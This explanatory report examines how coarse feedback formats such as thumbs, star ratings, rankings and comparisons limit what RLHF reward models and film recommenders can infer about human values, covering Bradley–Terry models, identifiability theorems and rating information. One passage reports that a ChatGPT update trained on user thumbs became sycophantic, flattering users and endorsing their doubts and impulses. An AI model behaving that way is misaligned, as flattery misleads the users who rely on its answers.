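# How the coarseness of feedback limits what a learner can infer about values

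## The four kinds of feedback and what a learner does with them

Some computer systems have to learn what people value from their feedback. A film recommender predicts what a subscriber will enjoy from the stars or thumbs they gave other films. A chatbot's developer asks people to judge its answers, then trains it to write more like the ones they judged well. This report calls any such system a learner. Its task is to infer a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number (its value) for how good it is to a person, and then to act on it.

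The learner does not observe values directly. It receives feedback in a fixed format, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, which limits what people can convey. With only those two options, someone cannot report that one bad answer would waste a reader's afternoon while another would put the reader in hospital. A format's granularity is the number of different responses it allows: two for thumbs, five for a star rating, and practically unlimited for free text. Coarse feedback slows learning and, more seriously, leaves out some facts about values however many people respond. Where the learner needs those facts, it relies on its designers' assumptions.

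### From answers to behaviour

The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's question. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and predicts the answer's value as a single number. Finally, they have the language model write many new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

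No person looks at most of the answers in that last step. The reward model replaces the annotators, so the training also lacks anything the annotators had no way to report. Commercial systems are more complicated than the three steps suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals at once. A film recommender uses fewer steps. It predicts the star or thumb rating a subscriber would give each unseen film and shows the films with the highest predictions first.

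### Three answers to a medical question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take in a day, and the chatbot drafts three answers. Answer A is correct and clear. Answer B is the same text with one misspelling. Answer C recommends a dangerous dose. Let their values be 10, 9 and −80. An annotator who judges them carefully would produce something like this:

| Answer | Value | Thumbs | Ranking | Stars | Written critique |
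|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 10 | up | first | 5 | "Correct and easy to follow." |
| B: one misspelling | 9 | up | second | 5 | "Correct, but one word is misspelled." |
| C: dangerous dose | −80 | down | third | 1 | "This dose could poison someone." |

Binary approval, such as a thumbs up or down, is a yes or no on a single item. A comparison is a choice of the better of two items, and a ranking puts three or more in order. A rating is a point on a numbered scale for one item. A written critique is free text on what is good or bad about an item and why.

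Every column loses some information. Thumbs and stars don't record the misspelling, because an annotator who is happy with both A and B gives both the top mark. Stars may also fail to separate C, which gets one star, from an answer that is merely useless. The ranking reflects the misspelling but doesn't show how much worse C is than the other two. Only the critique identifies the dose, which a developer would need to fix the answer, but it contains no numerical score, so somebody has to find a way to convert it into one.

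If B also recommended a dangerous dose, slightly less dangerous than C's, the values would become 10, −79 and −80. The ranking would still be A, B, C, but the thumbs would change to up, down, down and the stars to 5, 1, 1. The formats therefore can't be put in a single order from least to most informative. This change shows up in the thumbs, the coarsest format in the table, but not in the ranking, while a misspelling shows up in the ranking but not in the thumbs or stars.

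Papers don't always use these words in the same way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "critique" for a judgement of a single item, often just good or bad, and "granularity" for the length of behaviour the annotator judges at once.

### Order and size

Rankings and comparisons show which outcomes are better than others (ordinal information). To weigh a gain against a loss, the learner also needs to know how large the differences are (cardinal information).

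Suppose a developer has two versions of the chatbot. One always writes answer B, which misspells a word. The other writes A 95 times in 100 and C, which gives the dangerous dose, the other five times. With the original values, the second version averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−80) = 5.5, so the first is better, at 9. If B is worth −79 instead, the second version is better by more than 80 points. With the original values, mixing A and C is better than always writing B only if C turns up less than once in 90 answers. With the new values, it is better even if C turns up in 88 answers out of 90. The ranking of A, B and C is the same in both cases, so the learner also needs to know the relative sizes of the gaps between the values. It doesn't need the exact numbers, because adding five to all three values, or multiplying them all by ten, would change neither decision.

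Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same point about whole models. In their hypothetical example, one model fixes a critical medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100, while another has better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but its total value is 99.6 lower. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can pick the best model in every case.

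### How a reward model gets sizes out of choices

Yet reward models do output numbers, and most developers fit them to plain comparisons. The sizes come from an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have values $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that an annotator picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance is 50% when there is no gap in value, 73% when the gap is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each recorded choice is −log P, which is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if one point below.

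The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change its result. A reward model trained only on comparisons therefore has no fixed score that separates bad answers from good ones. Lambert notes that the answer an annotator chose need not be correct, only better than the other one shown.

Under the formula, the rate at which annotators disagree is evidence of how far apart the values are. If the values are 10, 9 and −80, about 27 annotators in 100 will prefer B, the misspelled answer, to A, the clean one, and practically nobody will prefer C to B. If they are 10, −79 and −80, practically nobody will prefer B to A, and about 27 in 100 will prefer C to B. Enough repeated comparisons would tell the two cases apart, provided that people choose as the formula predicts.

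Whitfill and Slocum give a good reason to doubt that choice frequencies show how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone will pick a text with an obvious spelling error corrected over the original, and nearly everyone will pick accurate health advice over dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are the same, so the formula assigns the same gap to both pairs. The frequency measures how reliably people agree on which answer is better, which can be very different from how much the difference matters to them. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair of answers, so there is no frequency to measure. A reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs, which softens the second objection but doesn't address the first.

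### Three limits that look alike

When people complain that feedback is too coarse, they may have any of three limits in mind, and the remedies differ.

A fact about values is identifiable if enough answers would settle it. If every careful annotator gives a thumbs up to both A and B, a million more thumbs will not reveal how much the misspelling matters. Paying for more of them would be a waste, so the designer has to change the format or add an assumption. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many different reward models can fit the same feedback, even when the feedback is infinite.

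A single response also gives the learner limited information. A comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes, while a ranking of three has six. When each response provides less information, the learner can make up for it by collecting more responses, though this takes more time and money.

Annotator noise is variation in answers that doesn't come from the value of the item. Annotators work under time pressure and may interpret their instructions differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that they may also reward wrong answers for sounding confident. Casper and colleagues cite three early language-model projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. If the errors are independent, averaging over more people removes them.

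Evaluators' errors are often not independent, and then they can leave a permanent error in what the learner infers, however much data it has. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value type A actions at 1. They value type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook the benefit. B's average value is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data would score A about 0.4 higher than B. Star ratings from the same evaluators might have given the right order, because averaging them accounts for the size of the occasional large gain.

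### Collecting many levels and keeping two

Developers often collect more detailed feedback than they use. According to Lambert, the most common way to collect preferences is to show an annotator two answers and ask for a rating on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows for a tie, and some early work on language models used eight points. Most commonly, developers then keep only which answer was preferred and discard how strongly. In the medical example, an annotator would mark A as slightly better than B and much better than C, but after the conversion the dataset would record only that A won both comparisons.

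Habit and convenience explain part of this. Comparisons are simple, and they fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Some evidence also suggests that the discarded levels add little. Meta used them in training Llama 2, by requiring a wider score gap where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but dropped this term for Llama 3 because the improvement had shrunk with scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that training on stated preference strength (how much better the annotator said one answer was) beat plain Bradley–Terry by 0.6 percentage points on a standard benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper attributes the small gain partly to noise in the strength labels.

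These results support collapsing the scale less than they appear to. Benchmarks for reward models mostly check whether the better answer gets the higher score. This is an ordinal test, so a reward model could become much better at estimating the size of the gap between answers without doing any better on the benchmark. The same caution applies to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that measured how much each kind of feedback helps to recover annotators' overall preference in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. Binary preferences provided most of the available information, and scores and written comments added only a little, but the target was the preference itself. The survey also found that the comments help to explain how large the scores are and why annotators disagree, and it concluded that the most informative format depends on the developer's goal.

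NVIDIA itself keeps some of the scale's detail in training. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators judge each of some 40,000 pairs on a six-point scale and justify each judgement in 10 to 50 words. They averaged the three most compatible judgements and trained their standard reward models with a formula that gives stronger preferences more weight. In their earlier work, this formula had done better than either plain Bradley–Terry or Llama 2's method. It does not use the written justifications.

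Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that designers set such weights by guesswork, with no account of how people choose between "slightly better" and "much better". The medical example supports their objection, because the gap between A and C is ninety times the gap between A and B, while a typical weighting counts a strong preference only three times as heavily as a slight one.

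Feedback from ordinary users is coarser still, and companies have been wary of relying on it. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta trained its social chatbots mainly on annotators' comparisons. Meta used predictions of users' thumbs-ups only to help select examples for further training, because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, but it withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably made this worse.

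### The order of decisions

A designer choosing a feedback format should start with the decision the learner will face. Picking the best of a few drafts requires only ordinal information, as long as the quality of each draft is clear. Training one model on millions of different questions requires cardinal information, because a gain on some questions comes with a loss on others. Simple comparisons provide cardinal information only with an added assumption.

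The kind of feedback a designer can collect also depends on who gives it. Paid annotators can read two long texts and write a paragraph about them, but users of an app will either tap an icon or do nothing, so the designer can only choose which tap to count. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses a heart emoji, on the grounds that hearts are plentiful enough, clear in meaning and correlated with longer-term satisfaction.

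The designer next chooses the format and its number of levels. Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparisons are easier to give than ratings and less prone to inconsistency, but that each one conveys little. Extra levels help only if annotators can use them consistently. The designer then picks a model of how values turn into answers, such as Bradley–Terry, and this choice determines whether training uses the levels that annotators marked or discards them.

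The last decision is whether to add a second format to supply information the first doesn't. In a small simulated grid world, *MAVRL* (2026) found that ratings located the goal but gave little information about the squares around it, while comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes overrated squares on the way to the goal. A reward model trained on ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals came close to the true reward function.

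## What each format can reveal with unlimited data

Even if a developer could collect as many judgements as it liked, some facts about values would stay hidden, and the format determines which. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether the hidden facts matter. A format suffices for a task if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same decision. Write $f(R)$ for the data that annotators with reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for the best decision under $R$. The format suffices if, for every pair of reward functions,

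$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

When answers are noisy, $f(R)$ is the probability of each possible answer, since unlimited data would reveal those probabilities exactly. If any pair of reward functions breaks the rule, no learner can be right about both, however it processes the data.

Rankings fail this test in the painkiller example because the values 10, 9 and −80 produce the same ranking as 10, −79 and −80 but call for different chatbots. The ranking passes if the developer only has to pick one of the three drafts to send, because A is best in both cases.

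### Single answers

Choosing between chatbots doesn't require the exact reward function. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all possible models identically exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, and $a$ a positive number. The constant $b(x)$ can differ from question to question. It does no harm, because every model has to answer every question and so gets the same bonus. The multiplier $a$ has to be the same everywhere. Multiplying the values by ten on the medical question alone would make that question count for more against the others, and could change which model is best. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, finds the same tolerance for the usual kind of training, in which the model may move only a fixed distance from its starting point.

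A format is sufficient for choosing between models if it determines the scores up to one common multiplier and a constant for each question. Exact scores also determine the multiplier and the constants.

Comparisons whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula hide only the constants. With unlimited repetitions the learner knows the probability $P$ that annotators pick A over B, and it can run the formula backwards:

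$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If annotators are all either more or less error-prone than the formula assumes, by the same unknown factor on every question, the learner also cannot recover the common multiplier, which it does not need.

Noiseless comparisons reveal far less, since they give only the order of the answers to each question. The values can change in a different way for each question without changing the data, as long as that order stays the same. For example, the values 10, 9 and −80 on the medical question could become 3, 2 and 1 while the gaps on a question about poetry grow a thousandfold.

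In economics, a lottery is an option whose outcome depends on chance. Suppose the developer asks whether an annotator would rather have B for certain, or A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, and varies $p$ until the annotator is indifferent. If A, B and C have values 10, 9 and −80, this happens at $p$ = 89/90, and if B's value is −79 instead, it happens at $p$ = 1/90. The value of $p$ at indifference equals the gap between B and C divided by the gap between A and C, so the developer can learn this ratio even from an annotator who makes no errors. The method assumes that the annotator weighs outcomes by their probabilities, which people often don't do.

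Choices between lotteries over the answers to one question don't reveal that question's scale relative to others. They can show that answer B is nearly as good as answer A, but not whether a medical question matters more than a question about poetry. Learning that requires choices that span questions, such as whether to correct the dose in the medical answer or the spelling in fifty answers to other questions.

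### Thumbs with a fixed threshold

Skalse and colleagues' test is easy to apply to binary approval, though they don't cover it themselves. Suppose an annotator gives a thumbs up to every answer whose value is at least some threshold $\tau$, and a thumbs down to the rest. The data then show only which answers pass. Any change to the reward function that moves no answer across the threshold leaves the data unchanged, even if it reverses the order of two answers on the same side. For example, with a threshold of 0, values of 10, 9 and −80 for three answers produce the same feedback as values of 1, 500 and −0.1.

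Even without noise, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can't identify the best of three drafts unless exactly one passes the threshold. They are enough to block every answer below the threshold. Comparisons can't be used for this because they only rank answers against each other and don't show where the threshold lies.

The picture changes if annotators make errors near the threshold. Suppose the chance of a thumbs up follows the same logistic curve as before:

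$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-\tau)}} \quad\text{so}\quad r = \tau + \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With unlimited data, even thumbs up or down, the coarsest format in use, is enough to recover the value of every answer if the approval threshold $\tau$ is known. Each thumb is equivalent to a comparison with an imaginary answer worth $\tau$. An answer that 73% of annotators approve is worth $\tau + 1$, and one that 27% approve is worth $\tau - 1$. If $\tau$ is unknown but the same for all questions, the values are determined up to a single constant added to all of them, which is less ambiguity than comparisons between answers leave.

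This depends on the threshold being the same for every question. If annotators are more lenient on hard questions, $\tau$ varies by question, and the learner can infer values only up to an unknown constant for each question, just as with comparisons. It can still choose between models, but it can no longer determine whether an answer is acceptable in absolute terms.

An approval rate depends on the spread of annotators' opinions as well as their average. If 84% of annotators approve an answer and their opinions follow a bell curve, the answer's average value could be 1 above the threshold with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, or 10 above with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two known thresholds identify both the average and the spread for every answer. If the developer also asked whether the answer clears a threshold one point higher,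 50% would say yes in the first case and about 82% in the second. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the averages or the joint scale of averages and spreads.

A rating works the same way but with more thresholds. A five-star scale has four, and if the ratings contain no errors, the learner knows only which two thresholds an answer lies between.

### Sequences of actions

A robot, or a chatbot carrying out a long task, earns reward at each step. Skalse and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process. In each state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, moves (possibly at random) to a next state $s'$, and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The value of a run is its return, the sum of its rewards, with each later step discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. Annotators judge whole runs or fragments of them, and the learner has to infer the reward for each step from those judgments.

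Runs have an ambiguity called potential shaping, which single answers don't have. Shaping assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. This never changes which behaviour is best. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\Phi$ is 10 at a halfway point and 0 everywhere else, the step into the halfway point gains 9. The step out of it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the return doesn't change. If $\Phi$ is instead $k$ at every starting state, the return of every run falls by $k$, so comparisons between runs stay the same.

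Skalse and colleagues' Theorems 3.7 to 3.12 list, for each kind of data, the changes to the reward function that leave the data the same:

| Data | Changes that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole runs (3.7) | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; any change on steps no run can reach |
| Comparisons of fragments, logistic noise (3.8) | Any change on impossible steps |
| Comparisons of whole runs, logistic noise (3.9) | Shaping with equal Φ at all starts; any change on unreachable steps |
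| Noiseless comparisons of fragments (3.10) | In every environment: a positive multiplier and any change on impossible steps. In some: every order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs (3.11) | At least: shaping with equal Φ at all starts, a positive multiplier, and any change on unreachable steps |
| Choices between lotteries over whole runs (3.12) | Exactly: shaping with equal Φ at all starts, a positive multiplier, and any change on unreachable steps |

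Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal more than exact scores for whole runs because fragments can be very short. In the proof, annotators compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The logistic formula then gives the reward for that step directly, as it did for thumbs with a threshold of zero. Few real annotators see such a question, so the theorem is best taken as an upper limit on what comparisons reveal in practice.

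Theorem 3.10 has two bounds because a noiseless ordering sometimes reveals the sizes of rewards. In one of the paper's environments, one action earns 1 and another earns $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice also earns $1+\gamma$, so a perfect annotator reports a tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another environment, only one step earns anything, and the ordering shows that this step is good but not how large its reward is.

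All the data in the table are enough to find the best behaviour in the same environment, except noiseless comparisons, which can fail when actions have random outcomes. The data don't determine the rewards for steps that are unreachable in that environment. If the system is later used somewhere those steps can be reached, the rewards it learned for them will depend on the learning algorithm rather than on the annotators' feedback.

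### Why errors help

An annotator who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. A perfect annotator prefers A to B every time, whether the gap in value between them is 1 or 1,000, so the choices don't show its size. Under the logistic formula, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, so their frequency measures it.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found the same effect for demonstrations, where the learner watches someone act. They prove that a person whose errors follow the logistic model can be arbitrarily more informative than a perfectly rational one. In simulations with 64 possible reward functions, all but one of the kinds of irrationality they tried improved the learner's inference at some setting, provided the learner modeled the irrationality correctly.

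The advantage can turn into a loss if the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues also found that treating a systematically biased person as noisy could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, an annotator who clicks the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the pair, will pick the option they prefer 90% of the time, so the frequencies carry no information about how much better one option is than the other.

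### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons can pick the best model in every case, however many comparisons the learner has.

In their three-question example, Model 1 gains 100 by correcting a medical error and loses by 0.2 on each of the other two questions, so it is better overall despite losing two of the three comparisons. If the correction were worth only 0.3, Model 1 would win and lose the same comparisons, but its total would be 0.1 lower than the other model's. Model 1 is better only when the correction is worth more than 0.4, and the comparisons don't show whether it is.

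The proof needs only two questions:

1. Take two models, the first better on one question and the second better on the other.
2. Take two developers who agree about which answers are better on each question but disagree about which question matters more, so that one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second.
3. Their annotators, judging one question at a time, produce the same dataset.
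4. An algorithm that receives the same dataset returns the same model, which is wrong for one of the two developers.

In the proof, the two developers also agree about every lottery over the answers to a single question. The proof therefore establishes a stronger result than the theorem. Even perfect knowledge of the relative gaps within each question would not be enough, because it would not determine how the scales of different questions compare.

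The theorem leaves open how bad the wrong choice can be, but *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives a bound. The paper treats a language model as a fixed collection of strategies, and training as learning which strategy to use on which question. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it must use the same strategy for many of them. Even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons, there is always some reward function for which the trained model falls short of the best possible model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is the worst case, and the shortfall may be much smaller for a typical reward function.

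Zhao and colleagues do offer a realistic example of the pattern. Models that reason step by step often stop and recheck their work. This backtracking prevents errors on hard questions but wastes the reader's time on easy ones. The researchers took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Like Model 1, backtracking can lose most comparisons and still be worth having, although the experiment didn't measure its value.

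### Reading gaps from choice frequencies

The impossibility theorem and Skalse and colleagues' results on noisy comparisons are consistent because they assume different data. The theorem assumes noiseless comparisons, in which the better answer always wins. With logistic noise, the better answer wins more often when the gap in value is larger, so a learner can infer the size of the gap from how often each answer wins. Whether a real developer can avoid the theorem's limit therefore depends on whether real choice frequencies reliably reflect these gaps.

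Choices reveal little about the size of a gap when nearly everyone agrees. Under the formula, a gap of 5 produces about one dissenting choice in 150, and a gap of 10 about one in 22,000. The gap of 89 between the misspelled answer and the dangerous one would produce fewer than one in 10³⁸. Unlimited data would reveal that gap in principle, but no one will ever collect enough choices to measure it.

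Careless clicks make this worse. If annotators hit the wrong button 1% of the time, no answer wins more than 99% of its comparisons, and the formula never gives a gap above 4.6. In the painkiller example, the learner would place A about one point above B, and C four or five points below B. It would then wrongly rank the chatbot that gives a dangerous dose one time in 20 above the one that misspells a word.

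If the developer had a series of answers between B and C, each only a point or two worse than the last, the learner could add up the small gaps. This requires comparisons that link the answers. *ResponseRank* notes that Bradley–Terry scores are identifiable only if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other (a strongly connected network). An answer that never wins therefore has no finite score. Similarly, if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the learner can infer little about how poems compare with code.

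The learner does not need to assume that the curve is logistic. Kallus shows that the curve can be entirely unknown, as long as the chance of choosing an answer depends only on the gap and the same curve applies to every pair. The learner then needs at least three sufficiently varied answers to a question. Suppose annotators prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C. The two gaps must be equal, so the gap from A to C is twice as large, and the learner can measure how often annotators choose the better answer at that doubled gap. If both smaller gaps give 73%, the logistic formula predicts 88% for the large one. If the true figure were 80%, the learner could use the measured curve instead. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar loop of three comparisons, each with a known margin, to recover an unknown scale.

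The assumption that one curve applies to every pair is harder to justify. Whitfill and Slocum object that people agree as readily about a spelling error as about dangerous advice, which implies that the curve is steeper for some questions than for others. Comparisons within a question can't reveal this, because a steep curve with small gaps produces the same frequencies as a shallow curve with large ones. Each question then has its own unknown multiplier, so the comparisons can't be relied on to choose between models.

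*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) takes this further. It lets the log-odds of a choice depend on the gap in value, on how much attention the annotator pays to that gap, and on a default leaning, such as a habit of picking the longer answer:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,(v_A - v_B) + \eta$$

If raters choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, the log-odds of choosing A are about 2. That could come from a gap of 2 with full attention ($\beta$ = 1) and no default, a gap of 20 with a tenth of the attention, or a worse answer ($v_A - v_B$ = −1) with a default of 3 in its favour. If attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, every reward function fits the data, and neither a larger model nor more of the same comparisons will help. If there are no defaults but attention still varies, the learner can recover only the order of the answers.

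A good fit to the data does not protect the learner either. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing A is $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$, or A's value divided by the total. Values of 1 and 0.01 give the same 99% chance as values of 0.1 and 0.001, so the values in each question can again be multiplied by a different constant without changing the choice probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall under this kind of noise grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

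The ratio formula and the logistic formula fit the same data, since setting $r = \log u$ turns one into the other. If three answers have logistic scores of 0, 1 and 2, their values under the ratio formula are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. A chatbot that always gives the middle answer has an average logistic score of 1, while one that gives the best answer 45% of the time and the worst otherwise averages 0.9. Under the ratio formula their averages are 2.7 and 3.9, so the ranking reverses. No comparison between these answers could settle which scale is right, so the scale has to come from other evidence, such as a choice between lotteries or an annotator's statement of how much an improvement is worth.

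### What annotators judge when they compare

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question whether an annotator's preference between sequences of actions depends on the value of what happened, as we have assumed so far. The usual assumption is that people prefer the fragment with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the larger sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

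Knox and colleagues propose that people judge behaviour by its regret, which is how much worse the actions were than the best available ones, given everything that could follow. They call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited comparisons generated by it determine which behaviour is optimal. The regret model is identifiable with or without noise in the comparisons, but the model based on the sum of rewards is not identifiable in three situations.

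A ranking can reveal information about the size of rewards if the annotator has already weighed the odds. For example, a safe action might earn 0, while a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better by 0.5 on average. If it is worth 9, the safe action is better by the same amount. An annotator who judges outcomes without error ranks win above safe above loss in both cases. An annotator who judges regret ranks both risky outcomes above the safe one when the win is worth 11, because taking the risk was right even if it ended badly, and ranks the safe one above both when the win is worth 9.

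Comparisons based on the sum of rewards also fail to identify the task when runs can have different lengths, and here noise doesn't help. A robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal should hurry, while one that gains 1 per step should never reach it. Adding 2 to the reward for each step turns the first task into the second, but it raises the totals of any two fragments of equal length by the same amount, so comparisons between them don't change. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3.8 avoids this problem only because it allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths.

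In the third situation, each fragment is a single step, so comparisons give no information about the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of RLHF for language models treat each answer as a single step.

They also asked people to compare clips from a grid-world delivery game. The regret model predicted the choices better than the sum of rewards did, and the reward functions it produced led to behaviour that fitted people's preferences better. This supports the explanation of the car example, but the game had no random outcomes, so the result doesn't show that people forgive an unlucky gamble. The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognise the best action, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder.

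An error in the assumed model of choice leads to errors in the inferred values even with unlimited data. Kallus makes this point about the curve that links gaps to choices, and *Sign-SZPO* (2025) warns that the resulting loss of performance can be substantial. For learning from demonstrations, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models without making the inferred reward function faulty. Skalse and Abate believe no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so a method that works only under the exact model is of limited use for learning what people want.

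### When order is enough

A ranking is enough when the learner never has to trade a gain against a loss. For example, a system picking the best of several drafts for one question needs to know only which draft ranks first. If it could do this separately for every question, it would never need to know how much better one draft is than another. The same holds for sequences of actions without random outcomes, if annotators rank all the possible complete runs from a given start, because the best plan is the top-ranked run. And if one model is at least as good as another on every question, it is at least as good overall, however large or small its advantages are.

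Order also suffices when all gaps are the same size. For example, if answers to mathematics problems are either right or wrong and every problem counts equally, the model with more wins has the higher total, provided annotators can declare a tie when both answers are right or both are wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to report a tie unless one answer is significantly better, but note that this works only for the narrow set of problems where such a coarse measure of success is good enough.

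A rough limit on how much the gaps differ can also be enough to identify the better model. Suppose a developer is confident that no gap is more than five times as large as any other. A model that wins more than five comparisons for every one it loses must then have the higher total. In the painkiller example, where one gap is 89 times another, the model would need more than 89 wins for each loss to guarantee this. Win counts are therefore less informative the more a task mixes trivial faults with dangerous ones.

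Finally, rankings are enough if annotators compare the same options the developer has to choose between. Someone who prefers one of two chatbots after using both for a month has already weighed rare serious failures against everyday quality, so the developer needs only that preference. But such preferences are slow to collect: Whitfill and Slocum remark that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two commercial models, whereas during training developers have to choose among far more candidates than anyone could try.

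## How much one answer tells: stars and thumbs in recommender systems

A film service gets only a few ratings from each subscriber, if any. A feedback format that would reveal everything given unlimited data can still be a poor choice if each answer reveals very little or if few people answer. Recommender systems offer good evidence on this trade-off because they have long used both stars and thumbs for the same purpose.

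### Rating the same film twice

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $V$ is a film's value to a person and $X$ is the rating they give it, the mutual information between them is

$$I(V;X) = \sum_{v,x} P(v,x)\,\log_2\frac{P(v,x)}{P(v)\,P(x)}$$

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount gained from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if half of all thumbs are up and every thumb matches the person's real opinion. A ten-point rating can carry up to 3.3 bits.

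The formula needs $V$, which no one observes. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, get round this by using people who rated the same films twice. Suppose the only link between a person's two ratings of a film, $X_1$ and $X_2$, is that both came from the same value. Then the second rating can't reveal more about the first than the value itself would, because it is only a noisy report of that value:

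$$I(X_1;X_2) \le I(V;X_1)$$

The left side can be computed from the ratings alone, and it gives a lower bound on the information that one rating carries about the value. For example, suppose people truly like half of the films, and each thumb has a 7.4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. People who rate the same film twice then give the same thumb about 86% of the time, and the mutual information between the two thumbs is 0.42 bits. One thumb carries 0.62 bits about the opinion behind it. The bound is lower because the second thumb can also be wrong.

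Kluver and colleagues call their two assumptions big ones. The first is that the errors in the two ratings are independent once the value is fixed. If they aren't, the bound can fail. For example, someone who clicks at random, remembers the click and repeats it a month later gives two ratings that agree perfectly but carry no information about the film. The same problem arises in a group where some people approve every film and others approve none, because each person's ratings agree without showing which films they prefer.

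The second assumption, that the value stays the same between the two ratings, matters less. If tastes drift, the ratings agree less often, and the result is still a lower bound, though a looser one.

The repeat ratings came from an older study by Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), in which people rated films on three scales. One was binary, one ran from −3 to +3 without a zero, and one had five stars with half-star steps. Kluver and colleagues computed these lower bounds:

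| Scale | Bits per rating (lower bound) | Most it could carry | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.423 | 1 | 42% |
| 6 points | 0.825 | 2.58 | 32% |
| 10 points | 0.813 | 3.32 | 24% |

Going from two points to six nearly doubles the information. Going from six to ten adds nothing, which fits the pattern in Kluver and colleagues' simulations: extra levels help until the rater's own inconsistency drowns them out. (How many points a scale should have also depends on how people use them, a matter for the discussion of ratings.)

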